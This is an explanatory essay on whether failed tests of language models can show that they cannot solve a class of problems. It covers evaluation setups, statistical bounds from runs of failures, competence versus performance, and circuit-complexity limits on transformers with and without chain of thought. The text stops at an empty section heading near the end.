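# Can tests of language models show that they are unable to solve a class of problems?

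## What a claim of inability says and what a test observes

Researchers usually test the limits of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by giving a model examples of one kind of problem and counting its wrong answers. If most answers are wrong, they often conclude that language models cannot solve problems of that kind. Puzzle experiments in 2025 led to a much-discussed conclusion of this sort, and AI developers use similar ones to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Whether the wrong answers support the conclusion depends on what "cannot" means, and people use the word for several quite different claims.

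### Sorting a list

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It processes text as tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of one. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, compares the training to autocomplete. The network predicts how a text continues, and each correction makes the actual continuation a little more probable in similar contexts. To answer a question, the trained model produces one token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until it stops. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once.

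Suppose the task is to sort a list of n numbers. The list [16, 5, 10] is one instance. The class is the set of all such lists, which is infinite because n has no upper limit. A model may write down the sorted list straight away, or it may first write out some working (the smallest number, then the next smallest), called a chain of thought, and use that text as a memory. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

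Herbold (2025), in *SortBench*, ran this test on seven models that newer ones have since replaced. An experiment like this, in which someone gives a model chosen instances and scores the answers, is a probe. For each kind of item, such as integers or English words, Herbold used ten lists at each length, doubling from 2 items to 256. Every list came with the same short prompt, and the lists were short enough that the question and answer fit in a window of 8,192 tokens. Scores fell as the lists grew, though the best model, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, came close to full marks.

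A probe produces a pile of records, and each failure among them has this form:

*model M, setup s, budget b, instance x: failed*

The setup is the prompt, the settings, the tools and the answer format. The budget is the tokens, attempts, time and money the tester allows. Carro, Mester and colleagues divide an evaluation into much the same parts in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). The setup in Herbold's probe included no tools. Herbold also ran some of the longest lists on the ChatGPT website to see summaries of o3-mini's reasoning, which sometimes included a remark that Python's own sorting function would be more convenient. The task is trivial with that function, but adding it would change the setup, s, in the record.

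An answer marked as failed may also be partly correct, or wrong for reasons other than inability. On the simplest lists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.998 out of 1 for order but 0.862 overall, mainly because it left off closing brackets and dropped or added items. In one *StepBench* (2026) task, models put the steps of a procedure in order. GPT-5.6-sol reproduced the reference order exactly in 86.8% of two-step procedures and 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. On a measure that gives credit for nearly correct orders, its score fell less, from 86.8 to 76.6. Some orders marked wrong may have been workable, since certain steps can be swapped. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a single failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis" because the model's output may have been unstable, the question ambiguous, or the program that reads the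 answers faulty.

### Four claims

From such records people go on to make claims of very different strength:

1. M failed these instances.
2. M fails *most* instances drawn from a given distribution, under setup s and within budget b.
3. M fails the class under *every* setup within budget b.
4. *No* model of this kind can solve the class.

The opening claim only restates the records. The word "most" extends it to lists that nobody has given the model, which is the kind of inference pollsters routinely make. If the tester draws lists at random, a large enough sample supports a statement about the untested lists. Ten lists per length is a small sample, but the tester could use more.

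A claim of inability covers every setup, and testing more lists does not support that part of the claim. Nobody draws setups at random from the set of all possible ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens, even before counting different settings and tools. Herbold deliberately used one prompt, reasoning that a basic skill like sorting should not depend on careful prompting. That is a fair requirement for a product, but it is not evidence about how the model would do with other prompts.

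The word "no" covers even models that nobody has trained yet, and the claim no longer mentions the budget. "Of this kind" also needs a definition, since it might mean one network design at any size or only the models on sale this year. Even a careful paper can generalize too far. Herbold tested seven models and concludes that "all current models" have trouble keeping long lists unchanged. The tests left out the Gemini, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families because they split numbers into single digits, which made some lists too long for the context window.

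Let R(M, s, b) be the share of instances, drawn from the chosen distribution, that model M solves under setup s within budget b. Let r be the share that counts as reliable, say 95%. A test estimates R for one s. The claim that M cannot solve the class within b means that R(M, s, b) < r *for every s*. The claim that no model of kind K can solve it means that R(M, s, b) < r *for every M in K, every s and every b*. Almost all the combinations covered by either claim are untested.

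### What one success or one failure can settle

A single success refutes "M never solves such problems", and a single failure refutes "M always solves them". No finite number of failures proves "never", and if the class is infinite, no finite number of successes proves "always". So far, then, failures and successes are symmetric as evidence.

Ability is easier to show than inability because a model can be set up in so many ways. M can sort if *some* setup makes it sort reliably, so a tester needs to find only one and check it on enough lists. M cannot sort only if *every* setup falls short, and each failed setup rules out just one of 10^5000 or more. A hundred failed prompts therefore add little support to a claim of inability, unless there is some reason to think that the untried prompts resemble the tried ones. The number of failures cannot supply that reason, but a mathematical proof or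 a good understanding of how the model works inside might.

The word "never" is also a problem because, under common settings, the computer draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. Any short enough answer then has some chance of appearing, unless the settings cut off unlikely tokens. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It would eventually sort a list correctly, but nobody would say it can sort. A lucky success disproves the claim that a model never succeeds, but not the claim that it lacks the ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore defines capability by the probability of success within a computing budget, with a threshold near zero for tasks practically out of reach and a higher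 one for tasks the model solves reliably.

A model that repeatedly fails to produce an answer may still be able to produce it, as an experiment in *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers gave models a definition and asked for the word. For the belief that countries should manage their international relations without seeking input from others, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21, but the right answer was "unilateralism". When told that the word begins with u, the model produced it in all 20 samples. The researchers calculate that 21 misses are compatible with a chance of success of about 14% per attempt. In another 20 attempts without a hint, models recovered 11.2% of the English words they had missed in this way, and giving them the correct first letter raised recovery by a further 50 percentage points.

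The letter may make the instance easier because it gives away part of the answer. Xia and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that a first letter almost never elicited an invented word, and that a wrong letter produced worse results than no letter. They concede that they cannot tell whether the models retrieved a stored word or searched among words that fitted both the definition and the letter. In either case, the 21 misses had not shown that the models were unable to produce the word.

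### Competence and performance

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects floated without support, the infants stared longer at the floating objects. They had expected those objects to fall, but their poor control of their hands had hidden this expectation when they handled toys.

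Firestone's other example is the opposite case. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tract may be the obstacle. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. His vocal tract could not explain this failure, so it was much stronger evidence of inability than the failure to speak.

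Obstacles for language models include prompt format, context length and limits on the form of the output, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). It adds that a model that cannot reply in the required format may still assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models made logical errors while writing proofs. When asked to judge the same inferences, they flagged every error and rated most of them trivial. Their failure matters to a user who needs a proof, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the models cannot tell a valid step from an invalid one.

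*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the general rule that a model's failure supports the claim that it lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation allows the model to have that capacity. The rule is sensible, but researchers can follow it conscientiously and still reach the wrong conclusion, as Firestone's own test case for machines showed.

The case concerns convolutional neural networks, a standard design for recognising images, which had great trouble learning to tell whether two shapes in a picture are the same. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) asked whether the cause was a poor choice of settings or "a systematic failure of the entire class of models". Firestone cited nine such networks that all stayed at or near chance, found that none of the superficial explanations fitted, and likened the networks to Nim, but allowed that some other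 test might yet reveal the ability.

A different training method later succeeded. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, used the same network designs and images but changed the training algorithm. The new algorithm, a form of meta-learning, looks for starting weights from which a network can adapt quickly to any of several related tasks. Under ordinary training, the networks mostly performed at about chance. Under meta-learning, a six-layer network was almost perfect on all ten kinds of shape. When tested on a kind of shape left out of its training, it still scored about 95% or more for seven of the ten. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that some transformers, which are a different network design, could learn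 the relation. None of these are language models, and the convolutional networks needed a different training method rather than a different prompt. But the earlier claim about "the entire class of models" had covered training methods that nobody had tried.

### Being able, and trying

Harding and Sharadin define a model as able to do X if there is some set of background conditions (a prompt, sampling settings and so on) under which it reliably succeeds at X when it "tries" to. A model is "trying" when its output is best explained as directed at doing X, and they don't use the term to imply anything about intentions.

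One proposed test of whether a model is trying to do X is to edit the input. The output should change if the edit matters for X and stay the same if it doesn't. For example, a model that is adding 23 + 34 will give a new answer if 24 replaces 23, but the same answer if "the sum of" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to reply 57 to everything also gets 23 + 34 right, but it isn't adding, because it would reply 57 to 24 + 34 as well. The tester runs many instances under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and checks whether the model succeeds reliably on the rest under at least one set of conditions.

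This condition changes how some failures count. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026) reports that a model called a geometry problem computationally infeasible and returned an empty answer. The benchmark scores that as a failure, whereas Harding and Sharadin would discard it. Herbold's lists of number words were supposed to be sorted alphabetically, so that "eight" comes before "one", but o3-mini often turned the words into integers and sorted those. That output is better explained as an attempt at a different task. But if a model returns 250 of 256 numbers in the right order, and its output changes accordingly when someone changes the numbers, then it tried to sort the list and failed, so the failure still counts.

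Harding and Sharadin discuss a known weakness of the account. Suppose a model is trained so thoroughly that it never attempts some harmful task under any prompt. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin point to an amendment from the philosophical literature that handles such cases.

For inability claims, it matters more that the procedure requires several sets of conditions but declares the model unable if there is no set in which it succeeds. Failures under several sets do not show that no such set exists, so a negative verdict goes beyond the tests behind it even on this careful account. Harding and Sharadin also identify a model by its design and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so further training produces a new model. A success after further training therefore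 refutes "no model of this kind can do it" but not "M cannot do it under any setup". They accept, however, that success after very little extra training is indirect evidence that M already had the ability.

Bowman, who works at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2023 that "positive results on well-designed measures are much more reliable than negative results". This is because models often fail a task and then do it correctly after the request is slightly reworded, and the better prompt frequently works across many instances of the task. Adding "think step by step" made models succeed on whole categories of math and reasoning problems that they otherwise failed. Bowman adds that one model's consistent failure is weak evidence that other models would fail.

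The qualification "well-designed" is important in that remark. Bowman warns that a single success is also weak evidence, since the person reporting it may have picked the best of many outputs, or the model may have memorised the example. Bowman also thinks that many negative results were sound and came from good-faith attempts to get the best out of the models. The models of that time had what looked like systematic weaknesses, even in areas as simple as handling negation.

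## From failed instances to a whole class

Suppose a model fails on some instances of a class, and a tester wants to know whether it would also fail on the rest with the same setup and budget. A mathematical proof would settle this because it would apply to every instance. For example, the sum of two odd numbers is always even because (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1) for any integers a and b. A benchmark, which is a fixed collection of problems with a scoring method, contains only a finite number of instances that somebody chose. A pattern can hold in many instances and still fail in the next. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every integer n from 0 to 39, but not for n = 40.

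If the tester drew a benchmark's instances at random, a run of failures puts a probable upper limit on how often the model succeeds. However the instances were chosen, failures on them do not prove that the model is unable to solve the whole class.

### Zero successes in n attempts

Let p be the unknown chance that a model solves an instance drawn at random from the class. If the draws are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a long run of failures becomes. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have made the observed run less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

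*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

After 10 failures out of 10, the true success rate could still be as high as 25.9%, and after 25 out of 25, as high as 11.3%. When all n attempts fail and n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation also gives Xia and colleagues' figure of about 14% for the 21 misses on "unilateralism".

The tester can then state with 95% confidence that the success rate p is below the bound. This means that if p were above the bound, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that p is below the bound, which would also depend on how plausible each value of p was before the test.

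A short test can easily miss a low success rate. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) covers 51 models and 20 kinds of logic puzzle. Models released before late 2024 solved none of the puzzles or almost none, and OpenAI's o3 solved 3.0% in early 2025. A model with a 3% success rate would fail 25 random puzzles in a row 47% of the time, so on a test of that length o3 might well have looked no better than earlier models. Success rates rose steeply from about November 2025. The paper concludes that the capability was new, not latent in earlier models. That is plausible, but the near-zero scores show only that the older models rarely solved these puzzles with the two strategies the researchers tried.

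A larger sample tightens the bound, but only for the models tested. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved none of 200 puzzles on three benchmarks. For n = 200, the bound is 1.5%. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved hard puzzles from one of those benchmarks, a sudoku variant called Snowflake, almost every time, in under a minute and with a few thousand tokens of output. The comparison is not exact because the April puzzles came from an earlier version of the generator, though some of them had extra clues. Both results can be correct, because the April bound applied only to three models with one kind of prompt and not to language models in general.

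### Which instances the tester draws

The bound assumes random draws, but a tester cannot draw evenly from infinitely many list lengths and so has to favour some over others. A model that could sort every list of up to 1,000 items but none longer would fail on infinitely many lists. It would still score 100% in Herbold's test, which stopped at 256 items, but zero in a test that began at 2,000 items.

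Instances of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. Computer scientists usually classify problems by their worst case, the hardest instances of each size, whereas a test score is an average over the instances the tester sampled. A standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of statements can all be true together. In the version called 3-SAT, each statement, or clause, offers up to three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". No known method is fast on every instance, but many random instances are easy. Almost every random set is satisfiable when there are few clauses per variable, and almost none is when there are many. The two outcomes are about equally likely only near 4.17 clauses per variable, where solving programs also typically take longest.

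A program that only counted clauses and variables, without doing any logic, would therefore score very well on instances drawn from the whole range of ratios. In *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, Richardson and Sabharwal raised this problem about earlier studies that had found transformers, the network design behind most language models, surprisingly good at deduction. Sets of logical statements drawn uniformly at random are not necessarily hard, so the choice of instances can make a model look better than it is, as well as worse.

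In *Natural Language Satisfiability*, Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2024) deliberately sampled from the hard region. They defined five fragments of English, each a list of sentence patterns, and filled the patterns with random nouns and verbs. They used only combinations of vocabulary size and sentence count for which 35% to 65% of random sentence sets were satisfiable. A theorem prover supplied the right answers. They then trained T5-large, a small and now very old transformer, on 120,000 examples from each fragment and tested it on 10,000 new ones, where guessing would score 50%. They also trained it on all five fragments together.

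| Example sentence from the fragment | Worst-case difficulty | Accuracy, trained on this fragment | Accuracy, trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some non-artist is not a beekeeper | NLogSpace | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Every artist who is not a musician is a writer | NP | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| Every carpenter admires some writer | ExpTime | 79.5% | 83.7% |
| Every carpenter who admires some writer is an electrician | ExpTime | 75.1% | 83.3% |
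| Some artist hates no beekeeper who admires him | NExpTime | 70.1% | 82.2% |

The difficulty labels rank the fragments by how fast the time or memory needed for the worst instances grows with their size. When T5-large learned each fragment separately, its accuracy fell as the worst case became harder, and Madusanka and colleagues conclude that complexity affects how well such models learn to reason. But when they trained the model on 600,000 examples from all five fragments, the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest fragments fell from 18 points to less than 5, although the problems were the same. They concede that this casts some doubt on how hard their instances were. No training instance had more than 34 sentences, whereas a complexity class describes what happens as instances grow without limit.

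Accuracy fell on larger instances. When the test sets contained 20 or more different nouns and verbs, compared with 6 to 16 in training, it dropped from 88.3% to 71.3% on the easiest fragment and from 70.1% to 58.0% on the hardest. The researchers also gave smaller instances to three chat models without training them on the task. Only GPT-4 did clearly better than guessing. Llama 2 usually didn't answer with the requested words. A new prompt with a worked example fixed that, but the model's answers were still no better than chance.

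Madusanka and colleagues conclude broadly that state-of-the-art transformers were "still far from learning the rules of inference" behind logical reasoning. They are more careful in the limitations section, where they write that another model design might behave differently, that they examined only five fragments, and that some instances from the hard region are probably trivial. The results date from the period of GPT-4 and earlier models. They are good evidence about those models on instances of that size, and better evidence than a test on randomly chosen ratios would have been.

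### Many runs on one instance

The formula for zero successes requires n different instances, but researchers often run a model many times on the same instance because the model's answers vary from run to run. Let p(x) be the chance that the model solves a particular instance x. The success rate for the class is the average of p(x) over all instances, weighted by how likely the tester is to draw each one. Twenty-five failures on x show that p(x) is probably below 11.3%, but they don't put the same limit on the average because they only measure the model's randomness on x.

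If the tester drew x at random from the class, then n = 1 and the formula gives a bound of 95%, which rules out almost nothing. If the tester picked x because models are known to fail on it, the result gives no statistical bound on the class.

A puzzle in *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) showed how much p(x) can differ between apparently equivalent instances. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) prints a typical wrong answer, in which Alice has four sisters and the model's output is 4 instead of 5, with a claim that it has double-checked the reasoning.

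*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), a later and fuller study by the puzzle's creators, used four variants with different numbers of sisters and brothers and ran each model at least 30 times on every combination of variant and prompt. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was almost never right with four sisters and one brother, but almost always right with one sister and four brothers. These results come from 60 runs per variant, and the gap appeared with all three types of prompt. Averaged over the four variants, GPT-4 scored 48%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4o 59%. Most other models stayed well below 40%, and many never gave a correct answer.

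Someone who knew only the variant with four sisters could have run GPT-4 a thousand times and become very confident that it was unable to solve such puzzles. If they had known only the other variant, they would have become just as confident that it was able to solve them.

Nezhurina and colleagues also checked whether the models lacked some simpler skill that the puzzle requires. In separate control problems, they kept the description of the family but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that had almost always failed the original puzzle did well on all of these. The question about girls even has the same answer as the original, M + 1, so the models could do the addition and count Alice as a girl. They seem to have had trouble looking at the family from the brother's side, which they managed for some numbers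 and not for others.

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) uses the Alice failures as part of an argument that the architecture of language models limits their reasoning. Such limits may exist, but this puzzle is poor evidence for them, because the same GPT-4 network nearly always solved one variant. Nezhurina and colleagues read correct answers from the better models and found that the reasoning was also correct, so the successes were not just lucky guesses. They call the ability fragile and attribute the failures to the models not recognising the same problem in its different versions.

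These results are now dated. By early 2025, reasoning models had already improved on them, though unevenly. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%, and their scores still varied widely between variants. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the newer versions of the puzzle, and their scores varied much less. Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that the companies' training data had contained similar puzzles. They name the small variety of their variants as a key limitation. Four or six sets of numbers can reveal an inconsistency, but they are not a random sample of family puzzles, let alone of reasoning problems.

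### Easy questions for the models of 2026

For models of late 2026, the closest evidence comes from a much broader test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. Every model answered every question six times, without tools.

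The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a family four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Part of the drop comes from requiring all 16 answers in a family to be right. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would meet that requirement in only 61% of families. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed six times out of six, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. By the formula above, even six failures out of six are compatible with a success rate of up to 39% on that question.

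Failure on one question was a weak predictor of failure on the others in its family. For each of the 12 best models, Kelly and colleagues looked at the families in which the model had failed at least once. In 61% to 85% of these, the model failed on only one of the four questions and solved the other three in every run. Different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial relations, which had passed a manual check for ambiguity, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. That question produced 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three together produced 11 in 324. A tester who used only that question could have cited failures by 15 models as evidence for a claim about language models in general.

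The leading models solved at least one question in nearly every family, and Kelly and colleagues conclude from this that the models rarely fail elementary tasks for lack of ability. That conclusion is too generous, because one correct answer in 16 is enough for a family to count as solved, even if the model always fails one of its four questions. On about 2% to 3% of questions, the five best models would not produce any correct answers in four attempts. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and some of the pictures in those questions may show details that a given model cannot pick out under any prompt. The test doesn't distinguish these cases from bad luck or unfortunate wording.

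The scores also depend on how the researchers selected the questions. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 failed it at least once in four attempts, and they selected the variants in a similar way. The 86% is therefore not an estimate for everyday questions. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting questions, so nobody had chosen the questions to exploit those models' weaknesses.

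Four people tried each original question once, with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. On the originals in the final set, they were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody tested whether people would get 16 out of 16. People and models also find different things hard. Among the questions the researchers first wrote, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, but had little trouble with counting objects, which was among the models' weakest areas. It is therefore risky to argue that a model that fails a question people find easy must also fail questions people find harder.

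### Unreliable or unable

Four failures in 20 random instances are strong evidence that a model is unreliable. A model that meets the 95% standard of reliability would fail four or more at most 1.6% of the time. Showing that a model almost never succeeds takes much more evidence. If it fails all 20, its success rate could still be as high as 13.9%, even with the one setup tested.

Unreliability is a weaker finding than inability, but it is often the one that matters. A company that wants a model to read invoices needs to know the error rate with the prompt it will use. It can act on that rate without knowing whether some untried prompt would make the model succeed. Small error rates also add up in longer tasks. If a task needs all 20 of its steps to succeed, and each has an independent 97% chance, the whole task succeeds only 54% of the time.

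Evidence that a model is unreliable is much less useful for showing that it is too weak to be dangerous, because someone who can check each answer and try again needs only one success. With a 3% success rate, 100 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, so a model that failed 25 times in a row in a safety test could still give that person a working answer.

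## What has been proved about the limits of transformers, and under which assumptions

A mathematical proof, unlike a series of failed tests, can cover every prompt, every instance and even models that nobody has trained yet. Theorists have proved many such limits for transformers. But the theorems describe idealised transformers that accept inputs of any length, and each one holds only for a certain type of attention, numerical precision and length of chain of thought. Many also rely on unproved assumptions that most computer scientists believe. In October 2026, AI systems showed that one well-known assumption in this field was false.

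### How a transformer becomes a circuit

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention scores every pair of positions, converts the scores into weights, and adds to each vector a weighted average of information from the others. A small network then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. In the decoders used in today's chatbots, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

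A transformer layer processes all positions at the same time, so a model with 50 layers performs 50 rounds of computation before it produces a token, whether the input has ten tokens or 100,000. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the limits that theorists derive from this by comparing transformers with circuits.

A circuit is a network of gates that compute with bits, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for every length n, which a simple procedure must be able to generate. The theorems refer to four classes of problems:

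- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. A gate may have any number of inputs, but the number of gates may grow only as a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.
- TC0 allows majority gates as well, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.
- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in n.
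- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. 3-SAT is one, because checking an assignment only means going through the clauses.

Each class contains the one before it.

Suppose a transformer has L layers and stores each number in about log n bits, which is enough to number the n positions. The score for one pair of positions then depends on c log n bits for some constant c, so a circuit can compute it from a table with 2^(c log n) = n^c rows, using a fixed depth and a polynomial number of gates. The averaging step adds up n numbers, which majority gates can do within these limits but AND, OR and NOT gates alone cannot. Each layer becomes a block of gates with some fixed depth k, and the whole transformer becomes a circuit of depth about kL. Since neither k nor L grows with n, the transformer can solve only problems in TC0.

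The argument does not depend on the weights, so it holds for every training method. It also holds for every prompt of a fixed length, because a prompt is just more input.

### Parity, for different kinds of attention

The parity problem is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The answer is yes for 1011. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so the answer depends on every bit.

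A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute parity by using a separate AND gate for each n-bit string that has an odd number of 1s, but this takes 2^(n−1) AND gates. Deeper circuits can use fewer gates, but Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, cites a theorem by Johan Håstad that a circuit of depth h still needs at least 2^(c·n^(1/(h−1))) gates, where c is a positive constant that may depend on h. For any fixed depth, this number eventually exceeds every polynomial in n, so parity is not in AC0.

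Majority gates make parity easy to compute. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether the string contains at least k ones. The number of ones is odd if, for some odd k, there are at least k ones but not at least k + 1. For 1011, the tests for 1, 2 and 3 succeed and the test for 4 fails, so the number of ones is 3, which is odd. The circuit has a fixed depth and uses a few gates per bit, so parity is in TC0.

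Whether a transformer without a chain of thought can compute parity therefore depends on its attention:

- With unique hard attention, each position takes information only from the position with the highest score. Such transformers stay within AC0, so none of them can compute parity for all n.
- With average hard attention, a position averages over all positions that tie for the highest score. With softmax attention, which real models use, every position gets some weight. If the numbers have a fixed number of bits, both types also stay within AC0 and cannot compute parity.
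- If the precision grows with log n, the known limit for both types is TC0, which contains parity. The impossibility proof no longer applies.

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a softmax transformer, with weights chosen by hand, that recognises parity with perfect accuracy. The claim that transformers cannot compute parity has therefore been proved for some mathematical models of transformers but is false for others.

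### Limits that depend on an unproved assumption

Theorists believe that many problems in P lie outside TC0. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists several that a transformer should be unable to solve if it answers immediately. One is deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one node to another. Another is simulating finite automata, machines that read symbols one at a time and store only which of a fixed number of states they are in.

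Their abstract calls such problems "provably unsolvable" for these transformers, but a footnote says this assumes that certain larger classes are not equal to TC0. Nobody has proved this assumption. As Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, even TC0 = P remains possible. If it were true, circuits of fixed depth could solve every problem in P, and the argument from TC0 would not prove any of them unsolvable for these transformers.

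Few theorists expect TC0 to equal P, but a proof that they differ does not seem close, despite progress in 2026. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a statement about circuits that add and multiply. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes it as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had long regarded as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP itself. The result does not separate TC0 from P. P versus NP also remains open, as Lance Fortnow noted that month in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

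Some limits have been proved without such an assumption. Every problem in TC0 can be solved with memory that grows only as log n, and a theorem from 1965 shows that computers with more memory can solve more problems. Deciding whether logical statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z..." are true takes more than logarithmic memory, so no transformer with logarithmic precision and no chain of thought can decide all of them.

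Chen, Peng and Wu proved an unconditional limit for a much easier task in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-layer Transformer* (2024). The input contains L tables, and the model must look up an item in one, use the result to look up an item in the next, and so on. Without a chain of thought, a decoder with L layers needs vectors whose size grows as a power of n to do this. With one more layer, an exponentially smaller model is enough. The proof relies on a limit on how much information the positions can pass to one another, so it does not assume that TC0 and P differ.

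This result depends on the rule that decoders pass information only forwards. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that proving a similar result for encoders, in which every position can receive information from all the others, would be a breakthrough in circuit theory. The theorem also treats L as fixed, and the power of n may be tiny when L is large, so it does not give a practical input length at which a model with dozens of layers must fail.

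### What a chain of thought adds

When a model writes a chain of thought, each new token becomes input for another pass through the layers, so the number of passes grows with the length of the text it writes. To compute parity, the model can write 1 after each bit if the number of ones so far is odd, and 0 if it is even. For 1011 it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last token is the answer. Each step needs only the previous token and the next bit.

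How much this helps depends on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with the input length n. The table assumes logarithmic precision and combines Merrill and Sabharwal's results with later ones from the survey.

| Length of the chain of thought | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite automaton can solve, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
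| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything that any computer can solve |

Transformers that write a chain of logarithmic length stay within TC0 because such a short chain has few possible contents. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^(c log n) = n^(c log V) different chains of c log n tokens, which is a polynomial number. A circuit can therefore include a separate part for each possible chain and check them all in parallel. Only one chain consists entirely of tokens the transformer would write, and the circuit uses the answer that follows it. Merrill and Sabharwal had given a slightly weaker limit, the problems solvable with logarithmic memory, which is also correct because that class contains TC0.

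For longer chains, the proofs show how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine moves a head along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer has no tape, so it writes one token per step to record the machine's state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. To find the symbol now under the head, it adds up the earlier moves to get the head's position, finds the most recent step when the head was there, and reads the symbol written then.

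Attention computes averages rather than sums, so a tape head position x appears as x/i at step i but as x/j at step j, and the two values do not match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this problem by pairing x/i with 1/i and scaling the pair to a standard length. Since (x/i, 1/i) is (x, 1) divided by i, the scaled pair is the same at every step, and the transformer can recognise the position.

This construction requires average hard attention and small changes to the usual design, such as how a layer rescales its input. The upper limits for linear and polynomial chains hold without those changes. For unlimited chains, a later result in the survey covers softmax attention with logarithmic precision.

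*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Bavandpour, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies the minimum chain length needed to solve a problem. With unique hard attention, computing parity needs a chain that grows at least in proportion to the input length n. Writing out the running parity is therefore close to the best possible method for that model. The proofs do not assume that any complexity classes differ, but they do not cover softmax attention.

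Transformers with a polynomial-length chain of thought have the same limits as any program that runs in polynomial time. For example, deciding who wins from a given chess position on an n × n board provably takes exponential time, so neither these transformers nor any other polynomial-time program can do it for all n. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times probably takes too much computation in practice, so a problem can be in P and still be impractical to solve this way.

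### When the prompt contains the program

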